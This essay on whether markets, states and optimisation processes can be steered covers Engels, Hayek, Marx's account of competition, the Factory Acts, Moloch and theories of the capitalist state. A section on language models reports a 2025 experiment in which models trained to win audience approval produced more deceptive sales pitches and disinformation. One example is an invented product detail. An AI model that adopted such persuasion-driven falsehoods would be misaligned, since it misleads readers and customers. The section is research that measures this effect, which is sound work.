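# Whether large institutions and optimisation processes can be steered by human intentions

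## What it means to steer a large system

Markets, states and bureaucracies consist of people, yet they often produce results that none of those people chose. Social theorists have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how far human intentions can direct such systems, and Marxists, anarchists, liberals and economists have given very different answers. AI safety researchers took up the question more recently because they worry that people may lose control of AI systems and of the institutions that come to depend on them.

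Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote in a letter to Joseph Bloch of 21 September 1890 that everyone else obstructs what each person wants, and "what emerges is something that no one willed." He compared this to a parallelogram of forces in mechanics, in which two pulls on an object combine into a single pull along the diagonal. History, in his view, combines innumerable such pulls. He insisted that each person's will still contributes to the result. He also wrote that history had gone this way "hitherto", which left room for the self-directing society that he and Marx hoped for.

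Engels's image implies, though he did not say so, that an outcome no one willed can still be much closer to some people's wishes than to others'. If one party pulls an object east with a strength of ten and another pulls it north with a strength of one, the object moves less than six degrees off due east, and the first party gets nearly all of what it wanted.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had described a similar mechanism more than a century earlier in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that anyone who makes plans for other people is opposed by everyone who has plans of their own. Nations therefore stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first man to claim a field for himself and his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson went too far when he added that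 no people had ever formed a constitution by agreement, since delegates in Philadelphia wrote one twenty years later.

The economist Friedrich Hayek took Ferguson's phrase as the title of a 1967 essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*. Hayek argued that people since the ancient Greeks had sorted everything into the natural and the artificial, which left no place for things like language or customary law that come from human action but that nobody planned. He also remarked that Marx owed the idea to Ferguson and Adam Smith. Although Engels and Hayek stand at opposite ends of politics, they largely agree about the mechanism and disagree about whether people should try to overcome it.

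To steer a system is to set a goal for it and reliably move it towards that goal, while keeping the ability to change the goal later. Many of the systems people try to steer are institutions, which are lasting arrangements of rules, roles and resources. In a public library, for example, librarians and readers come and go, but the lending rules, the post of librarian and the book budget remain. An optimisation process is any process that repeatedly selects outcomes that score higher on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. If lunch counters on a street close when they lose money, and newcomers copy the ones that make money, then after some years the street sells profitable lunches, even if every cook only wanted to make good soup. Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour and results match what particular people want, so the term means little until those people are named.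 A taxi driver who takes a longer route to increase the fare provides a service that is well aligned with the driver's wishes but badly aligned with the passenger's.

### Control and its four conditions

Much of the writing on AI risk warns of a "loss of control" without defining what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise even though it happens reliably. Success through luck, such as winning the lottery, does not count as control either. The definition applies to groups as much as to individuals, and a group that sets a goal can also help achieve it. The United States, for example, set the goal of a moon landing and pursued it through a programme that employed up to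 400,000 people.

Chin and colleagues name four conditions for control:

- Whoever steers must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense.
- The system needs a working control loop: it senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and then senses what the action changed.
- It needs requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for having enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.
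- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole, so that when the parts pursue their own aims they also advance the larger one.

Suppose a city council wants to halve traffic deaths within ten years. It must be able to adopt that target, which a deadlocked council cannot do, and to revise it later. If fewer drivers die but more cyclists do, the council may want a separate target for cyclists. It also needs a feedback loop, which starts with information about where and how people get hurt. Deaths at any one junction are rare, so officials also need injury records, and police files leave out unreported crashes. Someone then has to choose a remedy, a road crew has to build it, and someone has to check whether it worked, because without that check there is no feedback loop.

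Variety is the range of tools the council has. People die on roads because of speeding, drink, darkness, badly placed crossings and heavy lorries, and a council that has only speed cameras can address only speeding. Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do. A council may have the legal power to ban lorries from the centre, but if no councillor would dare to use it, the power adds nothing to the council's effective variety.

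Alignment matters because the council acts through departments. If managers in the roads department earn promotion by shortening journey times, they will widen the streets where the safety team is trying to slow cars. Both teams may do good work by their own standards while the number of deaths stays the same. The council could align them by imposing one junction design on the whole city, but its engineers would then be unable to adapt the design to an unusual junction. Chin and colleagues regard this trade-off between alignment and variety as common in systems whose parts have their own goals.

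The same failure can also fall under more than one condition. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. Chin and colleagues describe this both as a lack of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold, and as misalignment, because the pressure on NASA to reach 24 launches a year conflicted with its aim of launching safely. An engineer who considers only the seal will improve it but leave the launch schedule unchanged.

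Chin and colleagues largely let whoever sets a goal judge what counts as plausible and reliable. This weakens the definition, because an institution can still count as in control after giving up its harder goals. A party that drops every policy its opponents could block will achieve all of its remaining goals, but few of its voters would call that control. The range of goals an institution is free to set therefore matters at least as much as its success rate.

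Goals that nobody stated raise a related difficulty. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a goal from behaviour. Their example is the field of mathematics, which pursues mathematical truths although no one gave it that task. This helps in describing loose collectives, but it also lets an observer call whatever a market ends up doing the market's goal, and by that standard every system would be in control of itself. Engels accepted that a historical event could be viewed as the product of a single power, but he added that this power works "unconsciously and without volition". Nobody can give such a power a different goal, so the ability to reset a goal is probably the best single sign that someone is steering.

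Some social theorists reject the vocabulary of control. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never command it, because the system keeps reproducing itself by its own logic. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply is fair, but only where the shaping reliably brings about the result that someone wanted, and whether it does is disputed for many large systems.

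### Three meanings of "out of control"

People who call a system out of control may mean that no one intended its results, that no one can change them, or that someone controls the system but the people it affects do not. An unintended result may be easy or impossible to change. The second and third claims contradict each other, since anyone who controls a system can change what it does, yet people often make both about the same government or industry, sometimes at the same time.

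People may be able to change an outcome even if nobody intended it. No driver intends a traffic jam, but a city can often shorten one by retiming the lights. The political theorist Maeve McKeown builds on this difference between intention and ability in her chapter of a volume on structural injustice, which she and Browne introduce. She calls an injustice pure when it accumulates from many separate acts, as climate change does. It is avoidable when powerful agents could relieve it but do not, as with homelessness, and deliberate when they keep it going because they benefit, as with sweatshops. Bufacchi objects that McKeown does not analyse intention enough. This matters because benefiting from an injustice is weak evidence of intending it. A firm may profit from low wages that it did nothing to bring about.

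Adam Elkus gives a cautionary example in his blog essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019). Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses popularised the story that Moses ordered low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches so that buses carrying poorer people could not pass. Elkus writes that later research discredited the story, although nobody doubts Moses's prejudices. Ferguson had warned against the same kind of inference, noting that people credit the legendary founders of Rome and Sparta with designing institutions that actually grew out of the population's habits.

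The claim that no one can change a result is the hardest of the three to establish. Elkus takes his version from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In this version, people adopt a technology to improve their lives, arrange everything else around it, and eventually find that they cannot withdraw. A small example is users who work around a software bug for so long that they forget it is a bug. A larger one is armies that buy computer systems to become more flexible, then face opponents who act at machine speed, and delegate still more decisions to machines to keep up. No one hostile is directing any of this. But a system may stay the same only because nobody tried very hard to change it, or because those who could have changed it liked it as it was. A comparison with a similar system that people did change elsewhere is much better evidence than a record of complaints.

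People can be trapped in this way even by a process they started deliberately. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Elkus also discusses, a novice enchants a broom to do his chores, then cannot stop it or reset its goal. When he chops it in half, he ends up with two brooms.

Elkus illustrates the remaining meaning with a security writer's story about Jessica, a teenager who barely understands her old laptop. Intruders take it over and record her through its camera. The computer security industry developed to protect armies and large organisations, so its products suit customers with money and expert staff. Its engineers have a good deal of control over what they build, while Jessica has none. Better methods of control would not help her much if they only gave more control to the people who already had it. She needs a say in what the engineers are trying to achieve, or someone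 who will act on her behalf.

### Degrees, levels and whose aims

Steering comes in degrees. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, an essay from 1964, Hayek (1981) compared society to a crystal. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing each molecule, but can create the conditions under which one forms, and so choose its general character, though not its details. Hayek thought that lawmakers can similarly influence the kind of order that emerges by choosing general rules, but cannot decide where each person will end up in it. He saw this as a gain in power as well as a loss, because people can bring about far more complex orders this way than they could assemble piece by piece.

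Probably no one can steer a large system completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* treats unintendedness as a matter of degree and notes that even a dictatorship is partly the product of spontaneous processes, because people adjust to a ruler's plan for purposes of their own. Chin and colleagues also rule out absolute control, because no loop works perfectly and no system has a response to every possible disturbance.

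How much control someone has also depends on which level of the system is considered. A shepherd with a good dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. A delivery firm decides which parcels should arrive today and leaves the braking to its drivers. Giving up control of details often makes it possible to control the larger aim, because people lower down know things that people at the top do not. Losses can also stop at one level or spread upwards. Chin and colleagues point out that when the Titanic sank, some passengers lost their luggage and their arrival date but still achieved their higher aims of staying alive and reaching America. Most of those on board died, and so lost their higher aims as well.

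Whether a system is under control also depends on whose control is meant. When a driver steals a firm's lorry and sells the parcels, the driver controls the lorry and the firm does not. An observer who asks only whether the lorry is under control will conclude that it is, and miss that the firm has lost control of it.

Whether a system can be steered is a separate question from whether it is good for the people who live with it. No one steers the English language, yet it serves its speakers well. In the 1967 essay, Hayek explained such successes by arguing that institutions which coordinated people more effectively displaced those that did it worse. This is an optimisation process, and its results are only as good as the measure behind the selection. With language, that measure is close to what speakers need, because people keep using the words that get them understood. There is much less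 reason to expect good results where survival depends on something else, such as winning wars. Hayek himself did not think spontaneous order was automatically good. He wrote that most people's preference for a larger income over a smaller one will produce an order of some kind, but that a beneficial order also requires rules of morals and law.

Deliberate steering does not guarantee good outcomes either, because the four conditions apply to any goal. A secret police force can meet all four. Its chiefs set and revise targets, informers report and officers act on the reports, the force has a different threat for each kind of dissident, and it promotes the loyal. Chin and colleagues accept that losing control need not do harm, and give the example of a broken thermostat, which does not by itself freeze anyone to death. If the police chiefs lost control because the informers stopped reporting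 or the officers stopped obeying, most of the population would be better off.

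## How competition overrides the intentions of those who compete

A baker who closes on Sundays so that her staff can rest loses the Sunday trade to the baker across the road. If that trade matters enough, she will either open on Sundays too or go out of business. Soon every bakery on the street opens seven days a week, even if neither baker wanted that. Competitive pressure is the penalty that rivals impose on anyone who gives up an advantage for some other value. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx gave one of the most detailed accounts of this pressure and traced it to the way people use money in an economy that produces for profit.

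### Money that has to grow

A peasant sells corn and uses the money to buy clothes. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and it ends when the peasant puts the clothes on. A merchant starts with money, buys goods and sells them for more money. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, where the mark on the second M stands for the increase. In his example, a merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110.

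The merchant's exchange has no built-in stopping point. The £110 differs from the £100 only in size, so there is as much reason to enlarge the second sum as the first. Suppose two merchants each start with £100 and make 10% on every round of trade. One reinvests everything, while the other always spends the extra £10 on dinners. After 25 rounds, the first has about £1,083 and the second still has £100. The merchant who reinvests now does most of the trade, regardless of what the other wanted money for.

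Marx's German text calls value in this circuit an "automatic subject", which an older English translation softens to "an automatically active character". Money has no wishes of its own. They come from its owner, whom Marx describes as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will." Owners can adopt a different goal, but their share of the trade then shrinks and others carry on the circuit. No single participant can therefore change the goal of the whole process. Marx accordingly refused, in his preface, to hold individual capitalists responsible for conditions that had shaped them.

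He also had to explain where the extra £10 comes from, since cheating only transfers money from one person to another. He answered that employers buy people's capacity to work and get more value out of a day's labour than they pay in wages. Many economists reject this theory of value, but the argument about competition does not depend on it. As long as another hour of work adds more to a firm's sales than to its costs, the firm gains by demanding that hour.

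### Compulsion without a ruler

In his chapter on the working day, Marx argued that free competition subjects every capitalist to "external coercive laws", so overwork did not depend on the individual capitalist's good or ill will. A mill that runs its machines for longer can sell more cheaply, and its rivals must then match the price, find some other saving or lose their customers.

In *Mute Compulsion*, a doctoral thesis on the economic power of capital, Søren Mau (2019) stresses that competition imposes these pressures but does not create them. Rivalry between firms lengthens the working day, unlike rivalry between chess players, because firms must sell at a profit to survive and most people must buy and sell to live. Removing one ruthless mill owner would therefore change very little.

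Workers are under a related pressure. English law once used open violence to make people work. Under a statute of 1547, anyone who refused to work could become the slave of whoever denounced them. Marx thought that employers later rarely needed such force, because most people had lost their land and had nothing to sell but their labour. In his view, the "dull compulsion of economic relations" ("mute" compulsion in newer translations) was usually enough. The factory inspector Leonard Horner recorded an example in the late 1840s, when he questioned men who were working twelve to fifteen hours a day. Most said they would much prefer ten hours at lower pay, but so many spinners were out of work that others would immediately take their places if they refused the longer hours.

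Mau regards this as a third kind of power, beside violence and ideology. Those two act on people directly, by hurting them or shaping what they believe, whereas economic power changes the surroundings in which they have to make a living. The economist Milton Friedman held that market exchange involves no coercion, because a household can always produce for itself and will trade only if it benefits. Mau replies that most households cannot. Friedman was right that the spinners gained from having jobs, but that was also why the threat of losing those jobs worked so well. The pressure weakens when people have savings, unemployment benefit or a second employer nearby, so its strength varies a good deal between times and places.

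Marx called a related illusion commodity fetishism. He compared the market to religion, in which he thought people treat figures from their own minds as independent beings. A plate seems to be worth sixpence in the same way that it weighs a pound, although the sixpence reflects how potters, carriers and buyers currently deal with one another. Some interpreters use "fetishism" for people's real dependence on prices. Mau argues from Marx's texts that it means the mistaken belief that value is a natural property of things, and that this belief grows out of that dependence. On his reading, a pottery owner who saw through the illusion would still have to meet the same prices.

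Marxists call this impersonal domination, meaning that people are ruled by the economic relations they jointly reproduce, as well as by anyone who holds power over them. Moishe Postone put the idea at the centre of his book *Time, Labor, and Social Domination*. Earlier societies rested on open dependence between people, such as a serf's on a lord. In capitalism, according to the German theory group Krisis's summary of Postone's view, anonymous and abstract compulsions take its place. He thought these bind owners as well as workers. In a passage that Autonomies (2018) reprinted after his death, he wrote that overcoming capital would let people "become the subjects of their own social practices".

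Mau accepts much of this but thinks that Postone treats class as a side effect. A labour market can exist only if many people have nothing else to sell. Competition also affects owners and workers differently, since an owner who fails may have to look for a job, while a worker who fails may go hungry. Mau also rejects Postone's suggestion that a state administration could replace the market and maintain the same abstract compulsion, because officials would have to force producers to meet their standards, and that force would no longer be impersonal. This is a fair point about definitions, but planners who feel they must match a rival state's output could still drive workers just as hard.

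### The potters who asked for a law

At the beginning of 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit child labour. They deplored what the work did to children, but wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent it. Marx cited the petition in a footnote to his remark about the coercive laws of competition.

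A simple game shows why decent owners might need a law. Suppose two potteries each choose between short and long hours for the children they employ. The table gives one pottery's yearly profit in thousands of pounds, and the same figures apply to the other.

| | Rival keeps short hours | Rival keeps long hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Own hours short** | 3 | 1 |
| **Own hours long** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps short hours, an owner earns £4,000 with long hours and £3,000 with short hours. If the rival keeps long hours, the owner earns £2,000 with long hours and £1,000 with short hours. An owner who looks only at profit therefore chooses long hours either way, and so does the rival. Each earns £2,000, when both could have earned £3,000 with less harm to the children. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between the owners does not change these profits, but a £2,000 fine does if it is certain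 to be imposed for long hours. Long hours then earn £1,000 less than short hours whatever the rival does, so both owners prefer short hours.

The petition is fairly good evidence that owners really were in this position. Employers have a motive for blaming competition, since it excuses them, but these firms were asking for a restriction that would bind them too. They may also have hoped that a law would hurt smaller potteries more. In the cotton town of Blackburn, though, the small firms wanted a law. Marx reports that mill owners there agreed to shorten working hours until November 1871 because cotton had become expensive. The wealthier firms used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign.

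### What the Factory Acts achieved

Parliament had been trying to limit factory hours for sixty years. Marx took much of his account of these efforts from inspectors' reports, though he openly sided with the workers. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and employers ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833, which covered textile mills, banned most work by children under nine. Once fully in force, it limited those under thirteen to eight hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve.

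Employers could still place those hours anywhere within a fifteen-hour day. They moved children between rooms and shifts, a practice known as the relay system, until no inspector could tell how long any one child had worked. The state therefore had no working way to check whether employers were meeting its goal and correct those who weren't. Some manufacturers who obeyed the Act complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

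An Act of 1844 required factories to count the hours of all children and young people from the moment the first of them started work in the morning, and to set their clocks by a public clock. It also brought women under the twelve-hour limit. In practice men's hours fell as well, because most mills could not run without women and children.

A further Act cut the limit for women and young people to ten hours from May 1848, but many employers went back to relays, and local magistrates often let them. In Stockport the inspector rejected a relay scheme drawn up by a cotton spinner, Eskrigge. Eskrigge then sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using the same scheme, and afterwards introduced it in his own mill. Competition may explain why he wanted longer hours, but it hardly excuses his judging a case so close to his own. Horner brought ten prosecutions in his district, and magistrates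 supported him in only one. In the potters' game long hours always earn an extra £1,000, so a fine that courts impose one time in ten has to exceed £10,000 to deter anyone.

In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled for the employers. Workers held threatening meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, and some employers complained that the law differed between parishes. In August Parliament passed a compromise that set a working week of about 60 hours for women and young people. They could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and had to take their meals at the same time, so an inspector could now detect most violations with a clock. Another Act closed the remaining gap for children in 1853.

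Marx reports that the regulated industries grew impressively between 1853 and 1860 and that their workers' health improved. Mill owners who had fought the limits on working hours now boasted of the contrast with unregulated trades. The growth counts against employers' earlier claim that only relays of workers could preserve Britain's industrial supremacy, but it does not prove that shorter hours helped, since free trade or better machinery could explain it.

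Silk manufacturers had won the right to work children of eleven to thirteen for ten hours a day. Official medical inquiries found very high death rates in the silk districts, and the rate among women was higher than in the cotton districts of Lancashire. This comparison is rough and only suggestive, because silk towns may have differed in other ways. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to dyeing and bleaching works in 1860, to lace-making in 1861, and to the potteries soon after their owners' petition.

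### How fast the careless take over

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that owners calculate. Competition can produce the same result when nobody does, through differences in growth. Suppose careless firms start with 1% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while careful firms have the other 99% and grow by 3%. No owner ever changes policy. Each year the ratio of careless to careful business rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or about 1.9%. It has to rise 99-fold before the two groups are equal, which takes

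ln(99) / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 239 years.

If careless firms grow by 30% a year and careful ones by 5%, the same calculation gives a little over 21 years. The careless firms then need about another 21 years to reach 99% of the market.

A society can probably deal with the slower process. By Marx's reckoning, half a century passed between the first Factory Act and the one that completed the system in 1853. After 50 years of the slower process, careless firms would hold less than 3% of the market, and a law would mostly have to restrain a few offenders. After 50 years of the faster one, they would hold more than 99% and have most of the money to oppose a law, and almost no careful firms would be left to complain of unfair competition. Reformers therefore need to know the speed of selection as well as its direction, because the same parliament could be fast enough for one industry and far too slow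 for another.

Real markets can move faster or slower than this. Careful owners may copy careless ones long before they lose their customers, which speeds up the change. The change may slow later, because a firm that already has most of the customers will find it hard to keep growing by 30%.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made much the same argument in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), but without Marx's theory of capital. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, stands for the destructive side of modern society.

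In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others fall to $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again.

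Alexander generalised this into a rule. When people compete for one thing, and someone can get more of it by sacrificing something else that everyone values, those who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse. He applied the rule to arms races and to scientists who need publishable results, among other things. It covers cases that Marx's account does not, since generals can be trapped in an arms race without answering to any investor. But unlike Marx's account, it leaves out how competition can harm some people more than others. The fish farmers are all alike and lose equally, whereas long hours in the potteries harmed the children more than the owners, who kept the profits.

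According to Alexander, four things hold the process back. Competitors may have resources to spare, or they may run into physical limits, such as a worker's need for sleep. What they compete for may happen to match what people want, as when restaurants win customers by cooking well. Finally, people may coordinate, for example through a law. He feared that technology would weaken these restraints, and he hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and had no rivals.

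### How much room competitors have

Economists and liberals can reply to both Marx and Alexander that real competition is looser than these models suggest. Many firms earn more than they need to survive, because they have a trusted name, a patent or a good location, and they can spend the difference on other aims. Wedgwood could probably have afforded somewhat shorter hours on its own, despite what the petition said. The Factory Acts suggest that a whole country's industry can have similar room. A British inspector reported in 1855 that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week more than their English competitors, yet Marx called the English cotton industry the model industry of the country.

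Mau is less impressed by this kind of freedom. He regards the manager who behaves like an absolute monarch and the one who offers free mindfulness classes as using two ways to secure the same profit. That may be true from the owner's side, but the difference matters a great deal to the people who work there. A weakness of slack, though, is that it lets owners behave well without giving them any reason to.

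Selection favours whatever grows, so it can also favour careful firms over selfish ones if customers trust them more or their workers stay longer. Even in the potters' game, two owners who expect to go on competing can keep an agreement without a law. Suppose each works short hours until the other cheats, and long hours from then on. An owner who cheats gains £1,000 once and then loses £1,000 every year after, so cheating does not pay if the owner expects the rivalry to last more than one further year. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, which is much harder among 26 firms than between two.

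Competition is most likely to reward a harmful practice when the harm falls on someone other than the firm that causes it. In the 1860s, some manufacturers told a government commission that overtime wore out their workers early. If each firm had borne that loss itself, competition might have favoured shorter hours. But employers could replace exhausted workers from the many unemployed, so most of the loss fell on the workers and their families.

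Competition can also protect people from the powerful. A spinner can leave a cruel employer much more easily in a town with ten mills than in a town with one. This is why economists tend to look for economic power in monopolies and not in competitive markets. In Marx's own history, rivalry also helped workers in politics. In the 1840s the manufacturers were fighting the landowners over the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive. To win the workers' support, the manufacturers promised them a ten-hour day. After Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, many manufacturers fought the Ten Hours Bill, but Tories who wanted revenge for the repeal helped pass it.

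### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval would make AI systems less honest. They used two language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each have about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small even in 2025.

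The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who chose which of two versions of each text they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models further on the winning versions. In a second method, which they called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

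After training, the models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives the main results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harmful texts before | Harmful texts after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
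| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour increased too, though they stayed below 2% for both models. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

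The percentage changes make some of these effects look larger than they are. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three more misleading pitches among 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's 189% rise in disinformation on social media, about 32 extra posts, is much more convincing, but Qwen still produced less disinformation after training than Llama did before training. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

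A contest for readers evidently does not always increase disinformation. In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under text feedback and to 6.64% under the simpler method, while the model still won more often than before.

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales texts from the trained and untrained Llama models. The participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulated audience. El and Zou did not run this check on the other two tasks. Their experiment is also closer to selection by an audience than to a market, because no rival firm was retraining its own model in response.

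The simulated audience judged only the messages, so a false detail could win approval without risk of discovery. In one pitch, the trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. A real shop that made this claim might have to refund customers, but nobody in the simulation received the case.

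## Whether a movement that takes over the state can direct it

The pottery owners of 1863 turned to Parliament because no promise among themselves would have held. Many socialists concluded from such cases that if a state can bind every competitor at once, a movement that wins control of the state should be able to change the whole economy. Others on the left doubted this. Marxist critics argued that every government depends on private investment, and so has to keep investors content whoever wins the election. Anarchists argued that a state works by giving a few people command over everyone else, so revolutionaries who use it will become a new set of rulers.

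### The people in office and the job they have to do

In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the political scientist Ralph Miliband found that ministers, senior civil servants, judges and generals in Western countries came mostly from well-off families, had often gone to the same schools as company directors, and saw the world in much the same way. He did not think a socialist party could solve this problem just by appointing different people. In a later essay, published in Jacobin as *Beyond Social Democracy* (2018), he credited socialist governments with real reforms but wrote that, from Clement Attlee in Britain to François Mitterrand in France, they had never striven for more than "capitalism with a more human face".

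Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, replied to Miliband's book that the background of officials hardly mattered. He argued that a state has to hold a divided society together, which in a capitalist society means keeping the capitalist economy going. A miner's daughter who becomes finance minister still has to pay pensions out of taxes on wages and profits. Poulantzas thought the state needs some independence from individual capitalists because it must sometimes act against many of them in the interest of capitalists as a whole.

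Miliband answered that Poulantzas's argument left no room for officials' own choices, and made it hard to say how a parliamentary government differed from a fascist one. The argument also doesn't explain what pushes ministers towards the policies that owners need, since a capitalist economy may need certain policies without getting them.

### A veto that nobody has to plan

The sociologist Fred Block proposed a mechanism in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", a 1977 essay reprinted in his book *Revising State Theory* (1987). He thought other Marxists credited capitalists with too much foresight. Most owners understand what their own firms need, but not what keeps capitalism as a whole working. Politicians and senior officials, whom he called state managers, have to think about the whole system because their jobs depend on it. When investment falls, tax revenue falls too, and voters blame the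 government for unemployment.

Investors as a group therefore have a veto over policy, although none of them needs to intend it. Each investor only considers whether the country is a good place to invest, given its taxes, strikes and prospects. Block called their combined judgement business confidence. Lobbying wins favours for particular firms, but he regarded it as "the icing on the cake of class rule".

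He described what usually happens when a left-wing government attempts major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Higher wages and social spending cut into profits, so firms raise prices, and exports suffer. The government can then drop its programme or impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. If it chooses controls, owners fear for their fortunes and stop investing, so unemployment and shortages grow. It could then take over the firms and put people back to work, but it promised its voters gradual change and has no support for sudden change. The government then falls, either in parliament or to a military coup.

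One of Block's models was Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist president whom the army overthrew in 1973. Chile is a poor test of the claim that investors can bring down a government without conspiring, because the United States secretly funded Allende's opponents. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who lived in Chile during Allende's first year, gives more weight to politics. He told the magazine Phenomenal World that Allende did not control his supporters, who disagreed about whether socialism or democracy came first, and that a compromise with a centre-left party over nationalisation broke down.

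Block also had to explain why states had grown so much during the twentieth century if investors disliked such growth. He argued that the investors' veto sometimes fails. In a major war, the government controls the movement of money and military orders replace private investment. In a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so they have little left to withhold. Workers press for reforms at such times, and officials often agree because new programmes add to their own power. When business confidence returns, the reforms that help employers are the most likely to survive. Block counted limits on child labour and the working day among these, since they preserved a workforce that employers had been wearing out.

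The political scientist Charles Lindblom, who was no Marxist, reached a similar view in "The Market as Prison" (1982). In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Farrelly (2007) summarises his argument that many reforms bring automatic punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. A government has to induce people to invest or hire because it cannot order them to, which is why no serious party proposes to double the minimum wage overnight. Lindblom observed that democracy had never arisen without a market system, but he thought the market also kept democracy from developing fully.

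An economist could reply that some of these punishments are ordinary consequences of a policy. A café that cannot cover a doubled wage bill will cut jobs whether its owner is an investor, the town council or the staff. One test of whether private owners are constraining a government is whether a publicly owned economy would face the same obstacle.

A single firm that bargains openly with a government has a different kind of power from Block's investors, who don't need to talk to the government or to each other. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's ideas to one such case, Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

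### Taxing what shareholders consume

Przeworski and the political scientist Michael Wallerstein turned the argument into a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They wrote that the only distinctive claim of Marxist political theory is that all governments under capitalism must protect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth. The article concluded that this is false once the right taxes are in place, because almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is then compatible with continued private investment.

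The result depends on which profits the state taxes. Suppose a firm has £100 of profit, which its shareholders can spend now or invest for a year at 10%. The table shows what they can spend after tax in each case.

| Tax | Spend now | Invest, spend next year | Reward for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| 50% on all profits | £50 | £52.50 | 5% |
| 50% on uninvested profits only | £50 | £55 | 10% |
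| None now, 50% on uninvested profits next year | £100 | £55 | −45% |

An ordinary tax on profits halves the reward for investing, because the state taxes the £100 and then taxes the return on it. A tax on uninvested profits falls only on what shareholders take out to consume. It halves their consumption in both years, so they gain as much from waiting as before. A government could in principle use the revenue to pay for schools or raise workers' incomes without losing any investment.

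In the last row, the shareholders know that the tax is coming. They can take £100 now or £55 next year, and few will choose to wait. If t₀ is the tax rate this year, t₁ the expected rate next year and r the return on investment, the reward for waiting is

(1 + r)(1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀) − 1.

When the tax rate stays the same, the tax terms cancel and only the return, r, is left. A rise in the rate from zero to just over 9% is enough to wipe out a 10% return. This is why Przeworski and Wallerstein found that the state may still depend on capital in what they called a dynamic sense. A policy that does not harm investment once in force can reduce investment while firms anticipate it.

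Democratic parties cannot easily avoid this period because they publish programmes, campaign for months and then debate bills in parliament. A surprise tax might work once, but owners would then watch for the next one. Tax officials would also have to distinguish investment from consumption, and a director can easily report a villa as a conference centre.

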